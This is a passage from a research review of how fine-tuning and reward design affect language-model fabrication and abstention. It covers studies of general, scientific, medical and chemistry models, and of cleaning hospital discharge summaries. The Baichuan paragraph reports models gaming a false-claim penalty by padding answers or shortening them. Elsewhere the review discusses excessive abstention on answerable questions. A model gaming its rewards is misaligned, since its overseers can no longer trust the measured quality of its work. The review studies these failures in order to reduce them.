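Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the idea into a prediction about which wrong answers a model will give. Before a model has learned the answers to unfamiliar questions one by one, it can lower its loss by finding the single distribution of answers that does best across all of them:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

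Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the answer attached to example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The distribution $P$ doesn't depend on the question, so Kang and colleagues call it a blind guess. They predicted that a fine-tuned model would default to this distribution when it is later asked an unfamiliar question.

Suppose a hospital's training set asks which town each of 100 unfamiliar clinics is in, and the answer is Ashford for 50 of them, Dover for 30 and Margate for 20. A model that doesn't know where the clinics are does best by guessing the towns in those proportions, with an average loss of about 1.03 per question. Asked about another unfamiliar clinic, it will say "Ashford" about half the time, in the same tone as its correct answers. If the hospital changes all 100 answers to "I don't know", the model can bring its loss close to zero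 by always giving that reply, and it will tend to give it for new clinics too.

This is useful only if the model still answers questions about clinics it knows, so something inside the network has to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Kang and colleagues tested this on trivia questions with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They drew 12 answers to each question from the starting model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. One training set kept all the correct answers, and a second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". As test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set gave more wrong answers, while the model trained on the second said "I don't know" more often. A third training set assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random. The model trained on it abstained about equally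 often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the number of these labels matters less than which questions have them.

The clearest evidence that models guess blindly on unfamiliar questions comes from a multiple-choice experiment by Kang and colleagues. In the training data, they spread the correct answers to familiar questions evenly over A to D, but made the answer to unfamiliar questions B half the time and C the other half. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the right letter. On the least familiar ones, it moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was. It most likely learned this pattern from the unfamiliar training examples.

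Many real questions are only partly familiar, and Kang and colleagues say their account doesn't describe those well. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) tries to handle them by sampling many answers to each training question, scoring how well the model knows the answer, and weighting the example based on that score instead of sorting the questions into two groups.

### Rewards that favour guessing

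In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones with higher scores more probable. Schulman and Goldberg both expected this to help, since a made-up answer will usually score badly. But it depends on the score for abstaining. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options then earns an average of

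$$0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$$

When abstaining lost 3 points, the same as a wrong answer, guessing was the better choice, and the models guessed more as questions became less familiar. When abstaining had no penalty, they abstained more instead. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right, $p$, exceeds 60%, where $2p - 3(1-p)$ becomes positive.

Vempala argues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the training of current models usually penalises "I don't know" as much as an error. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks made models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions, and that adding artificial unanswerable mathematics problems reduced this effect. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar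 decline, and reports that rewarding models for efficiently checking whether a task contained all the necessary information improved abstention in four model families.

Long answers are harder to correct because a biography, for example, may contain one unfamiliar fact among nine familiar ones. Kang and colleagues used a reward model to score each fact, and found that it could give high scores to claims it had no way to check. A reward model trained on text from GPT-3.5 learned to rate unfamiliar statements highly, because many of the unfamiliar statements in that text were true. They trained another on text from the model it was built from, whose statements about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, and it learned to give such statements low scores. The table gives the average share of true facts in the outputs, according to an automated fact-checker.

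| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Then reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5 text | 53% | 54% |
| Then reinforcement learning, reward model trained on its own starting model's text | 64% | 80% |

The gain came mainly from stating fewer false facts, since the number of true ones stayed the same or rose. Asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model described a furry yellow dog and a boy called Jimmy. The last model in the table wrote one short sentence about puppets but wrongly called the show a series of short films.

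### Relabelling unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on their own training data, half of which was facts unknown to the starting model. They reported the share of test questions each model answered and the share of those answers that were right. Multiplying the two shares gives the last two columns.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Point in training | Questions answered | Right, of those answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
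|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Best epoch | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Correct answer | End | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | Best epoch | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" | End | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

At the best epoch, relabelling removed about three fifths of the wrong answers and about a sixth of the right ones. That seems a good trade where a false entry could hurt someone. Relabelling also removed most of the harm from long training, although the model answered slightly fewer questions by the end. But the model never learns the relabelled facts, so relabelling doesn't help a hospital that fine-tunes a model to teach it the names of its clinics.

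### Keeping an abstention the model already has

Shen and colleagues wanted models to learn new facts and still abstain on everything else. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on collections of invented facts. They then asked the models questions about a different collection of invented facts, and unanswerable questions about imaginary things.

The first measure of abstention scored each reply by its similarity to a list of typical admissions of ignorance. The practical maximum was about 0.65, and a score below 0.5 usually meant that the model had answered. On questions about imaginary things, Llama 3 scored 0.29 or 0.32 after ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the training set. A 2026 revision searched for common refusal phrases and also used human judges, because the search missed refusals in unusual wording. With ordinary fine-tuning, the share of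 replies that admitted ignorance fell below 5% on two training sets and below 20% on a third.

They link this loss to a shift in the network's activations, the vectors it computes while processing a question. In the starting model, activations for questions about real facts and questions about invented people formed separate groups. The groups overlapped after both ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA. The network may therefore have lost the internal signal that previously led it to answer "I couldn't find any information".

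Their remedy has two parts. The first freezes most of the weights, chosen at random, so that training changes only the rest. The second takes each training example $x$, replaces the name in it with another invented name to get $\tilde{x}$, and penalises the model for departing from the starting model's predictions on the result:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)\Big]$$

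The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. If the model is learning when one invented author was born, the penalty keeps it from giving that date, or any other, for an author it was not trained on. On the imaginary questions, Llama 3 abstained 95.4% of the time with both frozen weights and the name penalty, 80.6% with frozen weights alone, and 63.0% with the name penalty alone. It still learned the new facts almost perfectly.

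Freezing more weights reduced the shift in activations and generally preserved more abstention, with the best result at 80% frozen. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because freezing weights also limits every other kind of change. Shen and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, an earlier method that trains models to say "I don't know" to questions they can't answer. It failed about as badly as ordinary fine-tuning, so relabelling evidently doesn't protect abstention in every setting.

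### Invented terms in the training data

Relabelling requires finding out what a particular model knows. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, avoided this with HypoTermInstruct, a set of questions that mostly pair a real term with an invented one. They checked that the invented terms did not appear in three search engines or a large training corpus. The example answers explain the real term and say that the other doesn't exist.

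The experiment consisted of 800 fine-tuning runs in 400 pairs. Both runs in each pair used the same settings and 68,856 examples, but in one, 8,961 HypoTermInstruct examples (about 13%) replaced general instruction data. The table shows the median change in percentage points. "Base" models had learned only to continue text, while "instruct" models had already learned to follow instructions.

| Starting model | Invented terms handled correctly | Facts correct in longer texts | General knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety |
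|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −0.28 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.46 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | 0.00 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | +0.55 | −0.46 |

The gain on invented terms was very large for Gemma and close to zero for Llama, so the method depends heavily on the starting model. The gain in longer texts was under one point in every case, which suggests that most of what Gemma learned applied to questions like those in the training data. The losses in safety and general knowledge were also small. The safety loss was statistically significant only for the base models, and the general knowledge loss only for Llama instruct and Gemma base.

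A more serious worry is that these examples teach the model to deny that a term exists when it can only tell that the term is unfamiliar. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) gives an example of such a denial from questions about the video game Minecraft. A Qwen model was asked about copper horse armor, an item documented only after the cut-off date of the pages it could search, and said that no such item existed. The paper counts this as an error, separate from abstention. A clinical model that denied the existence of a newly approved drug would be making the same mistake.

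### How to detect excessive abstention

A model that always says "I don't know" never fabricates, so a low fabrication rate means little unless researchers also ask questions the model should answer. Thakur and colleagues score 300 unanswerable questions and 700 answerable ones separately. Among models that could search a game's documentation once, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained correctly most often, on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions, but attempted the fewest answerable ones, at 78.7%. When set to reason before replying, it abstained correctly on 73.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 96.0% of the answerable ones.

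Shen and colleagues similarly asked their fine-tuned models about real facts, and the models recalled 99.1% correctly. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel asked about real terms and counted two kinds of failure separately. Explicit statements of ignorance rose by 0.1 to 1.8 points, while replies that ignored the terms fell by 1.7 to 5.2 points. The models therefore gave slightly more substantive answers overall, which counting only "I don't know" replies would not have shown.

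The amount of abstention data also matters. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026), raising its share from 10% to 50% increased abstention by nearly 53% and lowered accuracy by 6.2%. For clinical notes, the equivalent check is to count the fields a model marks "not mentioned" even though the transcript contains the information.

### Learned guessing and interference

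The interference experiments do not undermine the behavioural account, because they measured accuracy on known facts. A model in those experiments could learn a million facts about random identifiers and lose very little of what it knew, but it would have scored just as well if it had also started to guess about facts it did not know.

The two accounts mostly explain different failures. Interference explains why a model that used to place Milan in Italy now places it in Greece, while learned guessing explains why a model that used to say it had no information about Jaime Vasquez now gives an age. Both can happen in the same training run. Kang and colleagues' result with the letters B and C is hard to explain by interference alone. Gekhman and colleagues' relabelling result fits either account, because relabelling removed both the examples of unsupported answering and the new facts.

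Resemblance between names may also affect abstention. Shen and colleagues applied their penalty to invented names placed in the same sentences as the training facts, and it helped most when combined with frozen weights. Perhaps learning a birth date for one unfamiliar author overwrites the "no information" reply for similar authors, much as learning Bergadena's country can overwrite Milan's. Researchers could test this by teaching a model facts about random identifiers and then asking it about unfamiliar people. If the model still abstained, the loss of abstention would depend on resemblance. If it began to guess, it would have learned a more general habit of guessing.

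## Scientific and medical models compared with the models they were made from

The experiments above used training sets designed to isolate one cause of fabrication. Developers usually train scientific and medical models on a large mixture of papers, textbooks and instructions. Comparing a released model with its starting model shows how the whole mixture affected fabrication, but not which part of the mixture was responsible.

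A fine-tuned model needs to be compared with the model it was made from. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports "hallucination" rates of 45% to 57% on medical question sets for three medical models, against 21% for the general model Llama 3.1 8B. But the medical models descend from Llama 1, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are older than Llama 3.1, so the gap may just reflect progress in general models.

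The evidence here concerns training. None of these studies compares a model's fabrications with and without a prohibition.

### How SciFactCheck scores a paragraph

In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to write about 2,500 concepts, in a test they call SciFactCheck. The concepts came mostly from highly cited survey articles, with 500 in each of five fields from engineering to the arts and humanities. The models were seven scientific models, a starting model for each, two Llama 2 chat models and two commercial systems.

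Every model received a request for a 200-word paragraph containing only factual scientific claims, then a request for references to support it. The first request is somewhat like a prohibition on inventing facts, but every model received it, so the study can't show its effect. The models wrote from memory, without a source record, so an unsupported claim here is one that a checker couldn't confirm in the survey article or on the web.

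To measure claim support, a program splits the paragraph into single claims and finds the five most relevant passages of the survey article for each. A small language model checks whether the passages support the claim. The score is the share of supported claims, with a penalty for very short answers. A second measure, VeriScore, checks claims against Google results and also gives credit for making enough claims. It was expensive, so the researchers ran it on only three of the seven pairs.

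For references, they devised a score called CiteVal. If a model lists $n$ references and $v$ of them exist in CrossRef, a register of publications, then

$$\text{CiteVal} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{v}{n}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{v}{5},\,1\right)$$

The 5 is the median number of references that the models listed. A model that lists ten references and invents six of them scores 0.53, and one that lists only two, both real, scores only slightly higher, at 0.57. A model can lower its score by inventing more references or by listing fewer, so CiteVal isn't a fabrication rate. It also doesn't measure whether a real publication supports the paragraph.

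The last two measures concern confidence. For the first, a program rates how certain each sentence sounds, from 1 to 6, and the researchers average the ratings. For the second, internal confidence, they average the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token it wrote. A value of 0 would mean the model gave every token a probability of 1, and lower values mean less confidence.

### The pooled result and the seven pairs

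The table shows pooled medians for the nine general and seven scientific models, excluding the commercial systems. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Measure | General models | Scientific models | Size of difference ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim support | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.15 |
| VeriScore | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.13 |
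| CiteVal | 0.182 | 0.000 | 0.22 |
| Assertive wording | 4.837 | 4.869 | 0.15 |
| Average log probability | −0.125 | −0.154 | 0.36 |

Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the scientific models are less reliable and less confident internally, but more assertive in their wording. They suggest that the models picked up the assertive style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. All five differences are statistically significant, but with thousands of paragraphs in each group even tiny differences would be. The gap in wording is 0.03 on a six-point scale, which no reader would notice. The gap in log probability corresponds to a typical token probability of about 86% instead of 88%.

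The pairs differ a good deal from one another. The figures below are means, with the starting model's score first.

| Starting model → scientific model | Claim support | CiteVal | Assertive wording | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | 4.787 → 4.793 | −0.360 → −0.374 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B → SciLitLLM 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | 4.782 → 4.747 | −0.116 → −0.173 |
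| Qwen 2.5 14B → SciLitLLM 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | 4.807 → 4.791 | −0.114 → −0.105 |
| Qwen 3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | 4.850 → 4.912 | −0.097 → −0.141 |
| Qwen 3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | 4.833 → 4.853 | −0.149 → −0.108 |
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | 4.765 → 4.821 | −0.166 → −0.228 |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | 4.793 → 4.802 | −0.205 → −0.169 |

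CiteVal scores fell in all seven pairs. Claim support fell by 2 to 7 points in five pairs and barely changed in the two SciTulu pairs. VeriScore rose from 0.604 to 0.629 for OpenScholar, but fell from 0.594 to 0.549 for the smaller SciLitLLM and by less than a point for the larger SciTulu.

The result about confidence is weaker, and "less confident but more assertive" is a poor description of scientific models in general. Only S1-Base 8B and SciTulu 7B became both less confident and clearly more assertive. Internal confidence fell in the four smaller models and rose in the three larger ones, often by a lot, and these opposite changes partly cancel in the pooled figure. The two Llama 2 chat models also skew that figure, because they assigned unusually high probabilities to their own words and have no scientific counterpart in the comparison. Without them, the gap between the group means shrinks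 from 0.031 to 0.013.

Shorter reference lists explain some of the fall in CiteVal scores. SciTulu 70B listed an average of 2.1 references per prompt, while its starting model listed 5.1. S1-Base 32B produced no usable reference for 304 of the 2,500 prompts, compared with 3 for its starting model. But SciLitLLM 14B listed almost as many references as its starting model (5.5 against 5.7) and still scored lower, so most of its fall probably came from invented references.

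### How far to trust the checkers

Abu Ahmad and colleagues had people with degrees in the relevant fields judge 958 claims from the two commercial systems. These annotators worked mainly from web extracts that VeriScore had found, which for arts and humanities came most often from Facebook. Two annotators judging whether the same claims were factual had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa between VeriScore and the annotators was 0.27, which may be inflated because the annotators relied on VeriScore's extracts.

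The claim-support measure, the only one of the two that covers all seven pairs, reached 0.05, barely better than chance. If the checker's errors are random, they would mostly hide differences between models, so the true losses could be larger than the table shows. But the errors may not be random, because a survey article can't support a true claim that it doesn't discuss, and a scientific model might volunteer more specialised details than its starting model. I would put little weight on a five-point fall in this score.

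The reference check did much better, agreeing with a human annotator on 90% of 115 references. The fall in CiteVal is therefore the best-supported finding, even though it reflects both invented and missing references.

OpenScholar's higher VeriScore is harder to interpret. Its developers built it to search a collection of 45 million papers, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues think this explains the gain. But the prompts supplied no documents, and OpenScholar's claim support fell. Sonar, a commercial system that searches the web, had the best CiteVal of all 18 models (0.451) and the lowest claim support (0.580). Retrieval may help a model name real papers without making its paragraphs more accurate, at least by this measure.

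### Medical models in pairs and in pools

Medical models gave mixed results in earlier comparisons too. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024) found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts on clinical tasks. On case challenges from the medical journal *JAMA*, OpenBioLLM 8B answered 17.9% correctly, compared with 57.1% for Llama 3 8B. The 70-billion-parameter versions scored about the same, at 66.4% and 65.0% respectively.

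One of their tests resembles the problem of clinical notes. It uses 20 fictional patient records, and one part checks whether the model notices when a record doesn't answer the question. Llama 3 70B scored 91.7% on this part and OpenBioLLM 70B scored 62.9%. The two models scored almost the same (81.7% and 80.2%) on questions about a long record that did contain the answer, so an ordinary comprehension test would not have revealed the loss. A smaller medical model, JSL-MedMNX 7B, was better than its general counterpart at recognising missing information but worse at the other two parts. The difference is hard to explain because the developers of both medical models haven't disclosed their training data.

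*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, which tested 15 models on 131 medical prompts, is more favourable to medical models. Its two medical models, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT, hallucinated in 64% of their responses, compared with 67% for the general models. The study counted seven kinds of hallucination, including false medical facts, invented citations and distorted patient details. The rates are high because the study used prompts on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already failed.

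Three points amount to about four prompts per model, and the automatic detector was only 82% accurate on labelled responses. The groups also differ because the general group includes commercial models, which did better on average than the open-source ones. Judging by the study's averages, the four other open-source models had a rate of about 77%, so the medical models may compare better with those four than with the general group as a whole.

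In the study, MedGemma made significantly fewer errors than its starting model, Gemma 3, in all seven categories. This is good evidence that a medical model can fabricate less than the model it was made from, although it comes from only one such pair, tested on deliberately difficult prompts.

### Chemistry claims that a program can check

Chemistry allows a much more reliable test, because software can check a statement about a molecule's structure exactly. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) followed one model through successive stages of training. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, for example when it turns a description into a molecule. The researchers extracted its claims about functional groups, which are clusters of atoms such as a carboxylic acid. They counted a claim as a fabrication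 if the group was absent from the input, the molecule the model proposed and, where the task had one, the reference answer.

Each stage answered the same 16,107 prompts. The unit is the single functional-group claim in the reasoning, not the final answer.

| Stage of training | Share of claims fabricated |
|---|---|
| Starting model, Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry, with written reasoning | 22.1% |
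| Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers | 22.6% |
| Further reinforcement learning that also checks the claims | 4.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning cut the fabrication rate by more than a third. Rewarding correct answers afterward did not reduce it further, very likely because two responses with the same correct molecule earn the same reward, even if one describes nitrogen atoms that the molecule doesn't contain. On the task of turning descriptions into molecules, about 31% of the responses that gave exactly the right molecule contained at least one fabrication.

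The false claims could persist because the answers hardly depended on them. When Li and colleagues replaced functional-group claims in the reasoning with wrong ones, 5.1% of 669 previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 41.3% when they made the same kind of change to the input.

For the last stage they used the reward

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.4\,\mathbf{1}[\text{no fabrication}]\;r_{\text{answer}} + 0.4\,(1-h) + 0.2\,r_{\text{grounded}}$$

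The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the reasoning contains no detected fabrication and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer gets no accuracy credit if the model invented a group in its reasoning. The overall error score $h$ runs from 0 to 1. The last term rewards naming groups that are present, up to five, and shrinks as the share of invented groups grows. Fabrication fell to 4.3% with no measurable loss of accuracy on the tasks.

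This is a large improvement, but it comes from a single training run, and the same program produced both the rewards and the final scores. The program recognises a fixed list of expressions, so the model might have learned to phrase some false claims in ways the program misses. The model also wrote its complete answer inside the reasoning more often, in 22% of responses, up from 14%. Li and colleagues suggest this could be a shortcut, because a model that has already written down a molecule can easily describe it correctly.

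Rewards of this kind are harder to design for medical advice. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a developer's report on a medical model, describes two ways for a model to exploit a simple penalty on the share of false claims. It can pad the answer with true but useless claims. If 2 of 10 claims are false, adding 10 such claims halves the rate from 20% to 10%. It can also shorten the answer until it says little that could be wrong. Baichuan's developers therefore group claims that repeat each other, give more weight to central claims, and apply the full penalty only once the model performs the medical task well.

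### Medical jargon and overconfidence

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. In the first test, the models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general model scored 76.1% and the medical model 74.1%, a difference that could be chance. In the second, they had to say whether a word in a patient's record was jargon that a layperson was unlikely to understand. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

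On the second test, the medical model got 368 items wrong that the general model got right. In 367 of them, it labelled an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon. It was also overconfident, meaning its answers were correct less often than its probabilities implied.

This does not necessarily contradict SciFactCheck, where the smaller scientific models became less confident. SciFactCheck measured only how much probability the models assigned to their words, while Keng and Sun compared probability with accuracy. A model can lose confidence and still be overconfident if its accuracy falls further.

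Keng and Sun then examined which parts of the network pushed the answer towards "jargon". Both models relied on largely the same parts, but UltraMedical gave some of them too much weight. Reducing those weights, without retraining the model, raised its score from 53.1% to 56.1%. The fine-tuning had apparently exaggerated a tendency already present in the starting model. However, the study tested word labelling rather than fabrication, and it covers only one pair of models.

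The overconfidence may come from instruction training rather than from medical text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after general training to follow instructions. Accuracy improved by 3.7% on average, while calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, grew by 13.1%. Another round of instruction training, whatever its subject, could therefore make a medical model more overconfident. However, *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini to report its confidence improved its calibration, including on medical and legal questions outside its training data.

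### Which parts of the training might explain the difference

The clearest lead is that models may invent fewer facts when something in their training checks their claims. In the chemistry experiment, the large fall in invented facts came when the model began to lose its reward for false claims. I think this comparison deserves more weight than the others, despite resting on a single run, because it is the only one here that follows one model through known stages of training. The other explanations are conjecture.

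SciLitLLM and S1-Base lost the most claim support (5 to 7 points). Before supervised fine-tuning, both went through continued pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the text of papers and textbooks. SciTulu and OpenScholar, whose disclosed training consists of supervised examples, lost 2 points or less. Continued pre-training on millions of papers may do more harm than supervised training on scientific tasks. The starting model could explain the difference equally well, because the SciLitLLM and S1-Base models all started from Qwen, and the SciTulu and OpenScholar models from Llama or its derivative Tulu. SciLitLLM's training also included three million general instructions, which may have changed its writing for reasons unrelated to science.

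The match between training and test could matter too. The chemistry model was trained on the same kinds of task it was later tested on, and its starting model was poor at them, so it had plenty of room to improve. SciFactCheck tested models on writing general paragraphs and reference lists, which the starting models could already do. Abu Ahmad and colleagues also mention forgetting as a possible cause. The interference described under "Models that lose known facts while learning new ones" or the learned guessing under "Models that stop saying they do not know" could also have contributed, but none of these comparisons tests for them.

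Separating these explanations would require training several copies of one starting model, changing only one thing each time. Keng and Sun tried to train a controlled medical version of Llama for this purpose, but the models weren't reliable enough to use.

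## Hospital summaries whose training examples contained unsupported facts

A doctor who writes a discharge summary has usually examined the patient, talked to colleagues and read the whole chart. A developer who turns that summary into a training example pairs it with whatever text the database holds, which often contains much less than the doctor knew. For example, the doctor may have listened to the patient's chest and written "lungs clear" only in the summary. Training on this pair teaches the model to add facts that its input doesn't contain.

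Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, counted unsupported facts in real hospital summaries and tested the effect of removing them from the training data. Their models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, are long out of date, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the training objective behind the effect is still in use.

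The evidence in this section mostly concerns training. One experiment, on how far models rely on supplied text, also tested an instruction.

### Labelling and cleaning 100 summaries

The notes came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. The input was the "brief hospital course", a section of the chart written for other doctors. The target output was the discharge instructions, in which a doctor tells the patient in plain language what happened and what to do next.

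Two sixth-year medical students, both already working in a hospital, labelled 100 of these doctor-written summaries. They marked every statement that the hospital course contradicted or did not support, as well as any medical falsehoods. The paper calls all of these "hallucinations". They did not mark standard advice, such as seeing a doctor if symptoms get worse. Each student spent 30 hours labelling alone, and the two then spent another 6 hours agreeing on a final list.

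Hegselmann and colleagues found 286 hallucinations, an average of 2.86 per summary. These included 52 unsupported conditions, 35 unsupported times and 34 unsupported medications, but no medical falsehoods. They stress that most were probably not mistakes by the doctors, who may have taken the information from elsewhere in the chart or known it without recording it there. Part of the mismatch also came from the researchers' decision to use only the hospital course as input. In the wider dataset, the hospital course averaged 552 words, while all the notes before the discharge instructions averaged 2,089.

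The made-up pair below shows how the cleaning worked. Its two errors are adapted from examples in the labelling guide. Suppose the hospital course reads: "Fall at home. Left humerus fracture, repaired surgically. Pain controlled with IV morphine. Arm in sling. Discharged home."

| Doctor's summary as found | Does the record support it? | Cleaned summary |
|---|---|---|
| You had surgery to repair your broken left arm. | Yes | Unchanged |
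| Afterwards, we switched you to oral oxycodone. | No, it mentions only morphine | Afterwards, we treated your pain with morphine through a drip. |
| Keep your arm in a sling for the next six weeks. | Only the sling, not the six weeks | Keep your arm in a sling. |
| Please take your medications as prescribed. | No, but the guide allows general advice | Unchanged |

The second row replaces an unsupported fact with a useful one from the record, and the third only deletes the unsupported fact. The researchers used both methods. Training on the original pair raises the probability of "for the next six weeks" after "sling", even though the record gives no duration. The model can't learn to look the duration up, so it learns to supply a typical one. From the cleaned pair, it learns to end the sentence after "sling".

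### What cleaning changed

Hegselmann and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with LoRA, once on the 100 original pairs and once on the 100 cleaned ones. They also tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning it, giving it five original pairs, five cleaned pairs or no examples in its prompt. Each version summarised the same 20 hospital courses, and the two students labelled the summaries without knowing which model had written each one. None of the prompts prohibited unsupported statements.

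| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary | Key facts missing per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on 100 original pairs | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on 100 cleaned pairs | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, five original pairs in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, five cleaned pairs in the prompt | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Removing unsupported facts from the training examples cut Llama's hallucinations by 40%, and the model left out no more key facts than before. The summaries stayed about the same length, so the model didn't improve just by writing less.

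Unsupported conditions and medications fell from 25 to 8 across the 20 summaries, accounting for 17 of the 21 hallucinations that disappeared. Contradictions of the record rose from 3 to 4. This is roughly what one would expect if cleaning the training examples stops a model from learning to add drugs or diagnoses but doesn't teach it to read the record more carefully.

In one synthetic test case, the patient's record included a suggestion to increase her metformin, a diabetes drug, after discharge, but no dose. The model trained on original pairs wrote "increase your Metformin to 1000mg twice a day", while the model trained on cleaned pairs wrote that she should see her primary care doctor about her diabetes medications. Both models wrongly wrote that she should continue antibiotics at home.

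Twenty summaries is a small sample, and the counts varied a lot from one summary to the next. If the two sets of Llama summaries were independent, the difference of 1.05 would be only about one and a half standard errors. Both sets cover the same patients, which probably makes the evidence somewhat stronger. The GPT-4 totals were 14, 8 and 9 hallucinations, too few to show a difference between the three versions.

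The experiment compares two training sets, but nobody labelled summaries from Llama 2 without fine-tuning, so either fine-tuned version could have fabricated more or less than the starting model. The version trained on the original pairs wrote nearly as many unsupported statements per summary as the doctors had. But the other version still wrote 1.55 per summary after training on examples with almost none, so much of the problem must have another source. The starting model's existing tendencies are an obvious candidate, since 100 examples may not be enough to change them.

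The study also shows a problem with the common practice of scoring summaries by the words and phrases they share with the doctor's version. Copying the doctor's unsupported facts raises the score. An older model called LED, trained on tens of thousands of uncleaned pairs, had the best overlap scores. But when the two students rated consistency with the record, LED did about as well as the doctors' original summaries and clearly worse than GPT-4.

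Removing unsupported facts from the training summaries by hand is slow, and GPT-4 was a poor substitute. With its best prompt, it found about 21% of the hallucinations in the doctors' summaries, and only 20% of the passages it flagged were hallucinations. Current models would probably do much better. A hospital could also give the model more of the patient's chart, so that it supports more of the facts in the summaries, but the experiment didn't test this.

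### Building the input from the answer

He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, avoided the mismatch by extracting the input from the finished text. A program splits an existing answer into short statements that can be checked separately. The model has to write the answer from these statements, so everything in the text it imitates should also be in its input.

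They used the same format for a test with eight tasks, including biographies, long answers to questions and news summaries. In the "full" version, the model must include every statement and add nothing. In the "partial" version, it may leave statements out but still may not add any. Every model received these rules in its prompt, so the results can't measure the effect of forbidding additions.

If $C$ is the set of supplied statements and $C'$ the set of claims in the model's text, the scores are

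$$P = \frac{\text{claims in } C' \text{ that match } C}{|C'|}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{statements in } C \text{ that match } C'}{|C|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, falls when the model adds something, and recall, $R$, falls when it leaves something out. The full version uses $F_1$, which combines the two, and the partial version uses precision alone. The table gives averages over tasks.

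| Model | $F_1$, full version | Outputs with perfect $F_1$ | Precision, partial version | Outputs with perfect precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (starting model) | 69.1% | 3.7% | 73.6% | 36.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 81.9% | 11.7% | 87.6% | 57.8% |
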